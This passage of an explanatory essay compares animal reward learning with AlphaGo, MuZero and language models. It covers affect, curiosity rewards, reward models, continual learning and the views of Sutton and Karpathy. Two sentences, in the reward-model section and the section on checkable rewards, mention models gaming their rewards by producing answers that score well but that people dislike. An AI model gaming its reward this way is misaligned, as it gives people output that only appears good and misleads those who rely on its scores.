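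Marblestone cites other evidence in Asterisk. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we might expect if evolution put most of its specific instructions there. Harvard researchers found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and make the mouse seek company, a kind of social reward that Keramati and Gutkin's theory leaves out. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to or further from the song the bird is trying to copy. The bird gets no outside reward at that moment, so its brain must generate the teaching signal itself.

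The songbird and hypothalamus results are good evidence that brains generate elaborate rewards internally. The count of cell types is weaker evidence, because these regions also control hormones, breathing and reflexes, and that work alone could require many cell types. None of this shows that Thought Assessors exist. Marblestone, who finds the theory persuasive, says that its details are far from validated and that Byrnes has not fully worked out how the circuits operate.

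Byrnes's theory also relies on a fairly uniform cortex, but the ferret experiments support this only for primary sensory areas. If the prefrontal cortex had its own learning rule, Byrnes could keep his steering subsystem, but his learning subsystem would contain more than one kind of learner.

### Is affect one more reward function?

Defenders of convergence can accept nearly all of this. A reinforcement-learning algorithm works with whatever reward it gets, so an engineer can replace "+1 for a win" with a homeostatic formula without changing the learning rule. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses such a reward in a deep-network agent. Byrnes's division even supports the defenders' view, since it places most of what is specific to animals in the steering subsystem and leaves a general learner that might resemble a deep network.

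Their opponents reply that affect does more than score outcomes. Dayan and Berridge note that wanted cues capture attention, so affect influences what an animal notices and can learn about. Affect also seems to control when learning happens. When a male songbird sings to a mate instead of practising, his brain suppresses the error signals, and his song doesn't change. Dickinson's aversion formed in a single evening, whereas even the fastest group of mice in Burke and colleagues' study needed about nine trials to learn what a tone meant.

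Garcia and Koelling's experiment is the best evidence for this reply. One group of rats experienced a taste, a light and a noise together, and then became ill. If illness were only a large negative reward, these rats should have learned about all three cues to the extent that they noticed them, but they learned only about the taste. Rats that received shocks instead learned about the light and noise, so rats could notice those cues, and no change to the size of the reward can explain why the ill rats didn't learn about them.

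But a bias of this sort doesn't require a new learning rule. The backpropagation weight update already has a learning rate, η, which an animal's state could raise or lower. If the songbird's η is 0.1 while it practices and 0 in front of a mate, the same rule steadily improves its song only during practice. Prepared learning would need different rates, or different error signals, in different circuits. Engineers already change learning rates during training and sometimes train parts of a network on different losses.

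Affect is part of an animal's learning system, and calling it just another reward function is too simple. Synapses may still change by a rule like AlphaGo's, but the evidence shows that a learning rule and a score aren't enough to reproduce how an animal learns. A program with the right rule but no control over when, where and how fast to apply it would learn different things than an animal would from the same experience.

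Govoni and colleagues raise another problem with the idea of a single reward function. They argue that the behaviour of living things can't in general be reduced to one objective, because animals face trade-offs, such as between speed and accuracy, that have no single best solution. The homeostatic formula combines several needs into one number, but someone has to choose how much each need counts. In animals, evolution sets these weights, and they may vary between individuals and change with circumstances.

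### Curiosity and human ratings in machines

Some programs have rewards that come closer to affect than the result of a game. One example is a curiosity reward, which a program gets for reaching new situations or for being surprised. In a common version, the program predicts what it will see next, and its reward goes up with the error in the prediction:

total reward = outside reward + c × prediction error

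The constant c determines how much curiosity counts. Suppose c is 0.5 and a program gets no outside reward in either of two rooms. If its prediction error is 0.1 in a familiar room and 0.8 in a new one, its curiosity reward is 0.05 in the familiar room and 0.40 in the new one. As the program learns to predict the new room, the reward shrinks and the program moves on.

This resembles the pleasure that young animals take in exploring and playing, which benefits them only later. It also accounts for novelty, a reward that the homeostatic theory can't explain. But a program with this reward can get stuck in front of a screen of random static, which it will never learn to predict. Animals soon lose interest in most such noise, so their curiosity probably depends on more than the size of the surprise. They also explore less when they are hungry or afraid, while the program's c usually isn't connected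 to any need.

Reward models are another partial counterpart. To train a chatbot, engineers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a network, the reward model, to give each answer a score, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. The chatbot then trains by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores.

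Like a Thought Assessor, a reward model learns to predict evaluations from a separate source and can apply what it learns to cases that source has never evaluated. The raters' evaluations also depend partly on their feelings, because people prefer answers that please, reassure or interest them. A chatbot therefore learns indirectly from feelings that evolution shaped.

However, the feelings belong to the raters. The score doesn't depend on any need or condition of the chatbot, whereas the value of salt to a rat changes with the rat's condition. The reward model also usually stays fixed while the chatbot trains, so the chatbot can find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Saccharin can similarly lead an animal to overestimate the value of a food. The animal has some protection because its body keeps registering the food's actual effects, but a fixed reward model isn't corrected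 until engineers collect new ratings.

### Does reward learning give programs moral weight?

If programs and animals learn from reward in similar ways, the likeness might matter morally as well as scientifically. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, argued this in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, and in a 2014 article based on it, *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* Pleasure and pain teach an animal what to seek and what to avoid. Algorithms much like TD learning seem to operate in animals' brains, and programmers run similar algorithms on computers. Tomasik concludes that these programs have some moral weight, though much less than animals do, including insects.

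He illustrates the argument with a standard training exercise in which a simulated rectangle from a programming library has to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The reward is 0 when the pole is nearly straight, −1 when it leans and −1,000 when it falls. It would be an outrage if a scientist did this to an animal, punishing it whenever the pole tipped and enormously if the pole fell.

The negative rewards make the program look crueller than they should. Adding 1,000 to every reward would change 0, −1 and −1,000 to 1,000, 999 and 0. In a task of fixed length, this raises every strategy's total by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the same even though no reward is negative any more. A minus sign therefore doesn't make a signal a punishment in the morally relevant sense.

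Tomasik himself gives several reasons for assigning simple agents very little weight. Their "reward experience" is bare, and they have hardly any awareness of their own emotions. Much animal learning is also unconscious, as when people get better at buttoning a shirt without noticing how. He also cites Berridge's work to show that learning and liking are separate processes. If Berridge is right, the match between TD errors and dopamine connects TD errors to wanting and learning rather than to pleasure, which makes the argument much weaker.

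Tomasik thinks that if any reinforcement-learning algorithms matter, those that estimate values probably do, because they seem closest to how brains work. AlphaGo's value network might put it in this group. But AlphaGo learned from large batches of positions, and Tomasik leaves open whether 50 updates made together count for as much as 50 made one at a time during an agent's experience.

He still considers the issue important because industry, robotics and video games may run so many of these programs that even a tiny moral weight for each would add up to a great deal. That holds only if the weight is above zero, and similar learning rules are weak evidence that it is, because people and animals can learn from signals they don't consciously feel.

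## Have systems since AlphaGo moved towards animal learning or away from it?

To tell whether deep-learning systems are converging on the way animals learn, we have to follow the same features through a series of systems, because comparing one program with animals shows only how alike they are at one moment. Four features are fairly easy to follow: how much a system relies on human examples, whether it learns its own model of the world, whether it keeps learning after its developers release it, and where its reward comes from.

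| System | Human examples | Model of the world | Weights change after release | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 30 million positions, then self-play | Rules of Go, supplied | No | Win or loss |
| AlphaZero | None | Rules of each game, supplied | No | Win, draw or loss |
| MuZero | None | Learned from its own play | No | Game result or points |
| Language model trained on text | Trillions of words | Researchers disagree about whether it has one | No | None |
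| Language model further trained on checkable rewards | The same text, then its own attempts | As above | Rarely | A program's check of the answer |
| Animal | Few or none | Learned, with inborn help | Yes, for life | Its own body and brain |

From AlphaGo to MuZero, the developers supplied less and less human knowledge. AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In *From games to biology and beyond*, his account of AlphaGo's first ten years, Hassabis (2026) recalls that AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and beat the best specialised programs. MuZero was not given the rules either, so it had to learn from its own play what its moves would lead to, as an animal does. Language models went back to learning from human examples, on a far larger scale.

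### How MuZero learns a model for planning

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three functions that MuZero learns together.

- The representation function turns what the program has observed, such as a Go board or the latest Atari screens, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the expected reward and a new hidden state.
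- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a real position.

MuZero looks ahead with much the same tree search as AlphaZero. AlphaZero applies the rules to find the next position, whereas MuZero runs its dynamics function, then runs it again on the result to look a step further.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of an earlier game. It observes only the start and then gets the five actions that actually followed. After each action, it should predict what happened in the game. Training reduces this loss:

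loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

This is AlphaGo Zero's loss with a term for reward added. The sum covers the starting point and the five steps.

In board games, the target for the value is the final result. Atari games can go on much longer, so there the target is the reward from the next n steps plus an estimate of what comes later:

target = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

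Here u₁ to uₙ are the rewards, and ν is the value that the search gave to the situation n steps later. With n = 3, γ = 0.9, rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and ν = 5, the target is 0.9 + 0.729 × 5, or about 4.5. This is TD learning over several steps, since a prediction moves towards a later prediction. The way MuZero learned Atari games is therefore closer to the standard theory of dopamine than the way AlphaGo learned Go.

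MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. But it practised each game for 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A second version reached about seven times the human score with 200 million frames, or 39 days. It learned more from each game by searching old episodes again with its latest network. *MuZero*, a post on DeepMind's website (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), reports that this made up 90% of the system's planning. Replay in rats also draws on past experience, though nobody knows whether it improves a rat's judgement in the same way.

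In Go, MuZero's search worked as well with its learned model as with the real rules, even when it ran for a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate in these games.

MuZero's learned model is also narrower than an animal's. It has to predict only rewards, values and policies, so its hidden state can leave out anything on the screen that doesn't help predict them. This makes planning much easier. But rats can learn to connect a tone with a light before either has led to a reward, and nothing in MuZero's training would lead to that connection, because it would not improve any of the three predictions.

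MuZero also learned each game separately. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that it was a general method for producing specialists. Dwarkesh Patel put this point to Richard Sutton in a September 2025 podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*. Sutton answered that the developers had never aimed for one agent that played everything. He said that a person's chess and Atari games are different situations in a single life, and that the same method could in principle handle both. But he also said that modern deep learning has no automated way to make what a network learns in one situation transfer well to another, which would matter a great deal for an agent that faced many situations in a single life.

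### Why developers returned to human examples

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) says that programs such as AlphaZero never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Human text offered a way round this because it contains examples of a huge range of tasks. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* notes that their chronology puts AlphaGo in an "Era of Simulation" and starts an "Era of Human Data" with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Silver and Sutton think AI became more general in this second era but lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself.

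At each point in a passage, a language model in pretraining gives a probability to every possible next word. The correct answer is the word that actually comes next in the text, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If p is 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and if training raises p to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69.

Animals also learn by prediction, but this training differs from theirs in other ways. One is that nothing the model does changes the text, much as the kitten that rode in the carousel couldn't control what it saw. A larger difference is that when someone uses the model, its prediction of the next word becomes its action, so it has learned what to do from trillions of examples of what people did. A young animal can watch its mother move, but it never receives the commands that her brain sends to her muscles.

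Reinforcement learning brings back some of what text training leaves out. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in a year-end review that training on automatically checkable rewards, mostly for mathematics and programming puzzles, had become a major new stage in 2025. He wrote that models developed strategies in this stage that look like reasoning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

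In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks the answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is then 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the words of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences, which are a simple kind of reward prediction error. AlphaGo's policy network improved through self-play in much the same way.

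The model now learns from the results of its own actions and can find methods that nobody showed it. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs. Silver and Sutton report that it then produced 100 million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. But a language model's first attempts depend on what it learned from human text, and engineers choose the problems and the checks. Many things that people and animals learn to do well have no answer that a program can check. The Decoder reports that Karpathy calls the reward functions for intellectual tasks "super sus" because models can easily game them, although he expects this kind of training to keep growing.

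Karpathy also doubts that learning to reason from rewards makes a model more like an animal. In *Andrej Karpathy*, his interview with Patel, he said that animals use very little reinforcement learning, and mainly for motor skills. That is hard to reconcile with Harlow's monkeys, which used the reward from one choice of object to guide the next, or with the experiments in which dopamine changed what rats learned about cues. His claim is more plausible for problem-solving, since none of these experiments shows an animal learning a long chain of reasoning from a reward at the end.

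### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's ghosts

Sutton told Patel that language models are built on the wrong kind of learning. On his account, animals learn by predicting what will happen, and by trying things and seeing what follows. They get no examples of correct behaviour, so "supervised learning is not part of the way animals learn". He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He argues that a language model has no goal in the world, so it cannot check whether it said the right thing. It may predict what a person will reply, but an unexpected reply does not change it.

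Patel objected that a model does react to surprises within a conversation, for example by dropping an approach to a mathematics problem when it detects a mistake. He also argued that children copy the sounds their parents make, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and process the food safely, so each generation has to imitate the last. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals.

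Rich Sutton gave a better argument in 2026 in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. A child who hears someone say "Paris" learns what sound to aim for, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move. Javed, Sutton's former student, added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, he would make a very different sound. So even when people learn from an example, they have to find the action themselves.

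Young songbirds seem to learn this way, using an internal signal for how close a note comes to the song they are copying. This supports Sutton's claim about muscles but counts against his claim that no basic learning process in animals amounts to imitation, because the bird is copying another bird's song. His claim about supervised learning is also too broad if it covers every error that indicates a correction. When the gaze reflex has to adapt to new glasses, for example, the image slips across the retina. The direction of the slip shows which way the reflex has to change, as a right answer would, although no teacher supplies it.

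In a reply on his blog, *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) agrees that animals do without supervised learning in the strict sense, because no other animal operates their muscles for them. But he disputes the idea that a machine could learn everything from experience, starting from nothing. He rejects both of the usual proofs that this is possible, AlphaZero and animals. He considers Go too simple and closed, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", and argues that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, so they use pretraining on text as a poor substitute.

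Karpathy concludes that today's developers are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. By ghosts he means imperfect replicas distilled from human documents. He thinks further training might make these ghosts more like animals, or the two might stay permanently different, as planes and birds are.

The zebra is a strong example of inborn skill, but inborn skill can't fully explain Sutton's favourite case, a squirrel that gets into a bird feeder whatever obstacles its owner puts in the way. Evolution can't have prepared the squirrel for each new design. An adequate theory has to explain what both animals do. Karpathy partly accepts this. He told Patel that pretraining fills a network with knowledge and, separately, builds circuits that can learn from new material. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls a "cognitive core". Such a network would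 be closer to what a genome passes on.

Sutton and Karpathy therefore agree that language models do not acquire their abilities as animals do, but they disagree about whether this should concern engineers. Karpathy does see some unplanned similarities. He compares the transformer, the network design behind language models, to a piece of cortex because it can learn patterns in sound, video or text. But this similarity concerns what the design can do, and leaves open whether weights and synapses change by similar rules.

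### Projects that aim at learning from experience

Silver and Sutton want to combine the range of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover new things. Their agents would learn from one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. They would act through computers and instruments as well as text, and would plan using a model of the world that they kept correcting. Their rewards would depend on the results of their actions. For example, an agent that suggested a cake recipe would be rewarded based on how the cake tasted to someone who ate it, whereas today an expert might rate the recipe without baking it.

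They also propose a network that determines which signals count towards the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, then adjust the mix if the user is dissatisfied. This is closer to affective feedback than a fixed score, because the value of an outcome can change with circumstances. But, as with a chatbot's reward model, the reward is based on people's needs rather than the agent's own.

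The best evidence in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a program can check step by step. AlphaProof shows that learning from experience can work outside Go, but not that it works for tasks like baking a cake or improving someone's fitness, where feedback is slow and noisy and the agent can't make 100 million attempts.

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he became a director of a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. A person who knew of his plans described the aim as a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. At the time of the report, the company was recruiting researchers and looking for investors, and had no system to evaluate.

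Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually, form their own abstractions and use them to plan. They reason from what they call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other minds as complex as the agent's own, so no agent can learn all of it in advance, and each has to keep adjusting to the part it encounters.

MuZero learns a model and then plans with it, although Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody in the field has yet built a system that does this. Javed says, more accurately, that no system does it with abstractions it has discovered for itself. MuZero's model predicts the result of one action at a time, while a person can plan a trip between two cities without imagining each step to the airport.

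Oak Lab's long-term target is a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, since storing that many weights would probably take more power than that. Sutton expects computers to become about a hundred times more efficient in ten years, in which case a mind that would meet the target then would use 2,000 watts on today's computers. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first. The lab had plans but no results when the two men described it.

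Hassabis, by contrast, expects general intelligence to need the world models of Gemini, Google's main language model, combined with AlphaGo's search and planning and with specialised tools. His plan uses human data, which Sutton wants to do without. Hassabis has more results than the others, including AlphaProof, but he presents his systems as ways to advance science and does not aim to make them like animals.

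### Why learning usually stops at release

Sutton says that all animal learning is continual, and that only AI researchers need a special term for it. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A released language model usually can't make a lasting change of this kind because its weights stay fixed.

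Developers have a good reason to keep a network's weights fixed after training. When a network trains on something new, it can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs by weights of 1 and 0 and adds the results. In an old situation the inputs are 1 and 0, and the output is correctly 1. In a new situation both inputs are 1 and the output should be 3, but it is only 1, so the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight rises by 1. The output in the new situation is now 3, but the output in the old one has gone from 1 to 2.

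One remedy, which Sutton calls step-size optimisation, gives every weight its own learning rate. If the rates are 0.05 and 0.95, the weights become 1.1 and 1.9. The new output is again 3, but the old output rises only to 1.1. The network also has to learn which weights should change slowly, which is the hard part. For this reason, Javed doubts that the method could simply be applied to an existing language model, and he would train one from scratch instead.

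Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard networks trained on one task after another gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Sutton's explanation is that the random weights at the start of training give the network a variety of units to build on, and that this variety runs out. The team's method, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of little-used units to new random weights, and ordinary backpropagation then develops the useful ones. Brains also form new synapses throughout life, but the parallel is loose because the method resets whole units.

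Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" and that he hopes to combine the two remedies in the next couple of years. He has a company to build, so he has an interest in this forecast. Some commercial systems do change after release. Javed cites two models from Cursor, a maker of programming software, which update their weights with data from large numbers of users. Large batches make forgetting less of a problem, but the model then learns what suits users in general, whereas an animal learns from its own experience.

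Defenders of language models reply that a network with fixed weights can still learn through its temporary activity. Patel compared how much information one version of Llama 3 stores in each. Its weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token, while its temporary activity takes up about 320 kilobytes per token during use, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the temporary activity to working memory.

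This fairly closely matches the proposal that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to learn quickly through its activity. But a model normally loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends. Developers can have it write notes and read them next time, which works well for facts and instructions but would work less well for skills, just as written notes would be little help to someone who can't ride a bicycle. The Decoder reports that Karpathy wants models to keep lessons as text, and that he compares this with the way the brain consolidates memories in sleep. Consolidation changes synapses, however, and these models still mostly lack a way to turn recent experience into lasting changes in their weights.

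### Has ability risen without resemblance?

AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard, using an approach that Hassabis says was inspired by AlphaGo.

Judged by the features in the table, Gemini is in some ways less like an animal than AlphaGo was. It learned from far more human examples, although AlphaGo's successors had already done without them. Unlike AlphaGo, it handles many subjects with one network. But it gained that breadth by reading what people wrote about those subjects, which is weak evidence that it learns as an animal does.

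Patel pointed out to Sutton that AI systems solve hard mathematics problems, which almost no animal can do, but don't learn continually, which all mammals do. Sutton thinks mathematics suits machines because it resembles planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience. The medals fit this view, because a formal proof, like Go, has exact rules and a clear result, so a system can become very good at it without most of the abilities a squirrel needs.
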